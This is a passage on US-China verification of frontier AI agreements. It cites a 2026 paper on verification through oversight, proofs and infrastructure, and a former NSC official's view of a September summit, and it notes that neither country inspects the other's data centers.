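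Researchers from both countries are working on what a future agreement could check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both sides accept will require more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two governments could bear, according to VOA. VOA also reports that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

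None of these arrangements gives one country's inspectors the right to enter data centers in another. For now, the United States and China inspect none of each other's data centers, and each government has to rely on its own intelligence and what the other chooses to disclose.
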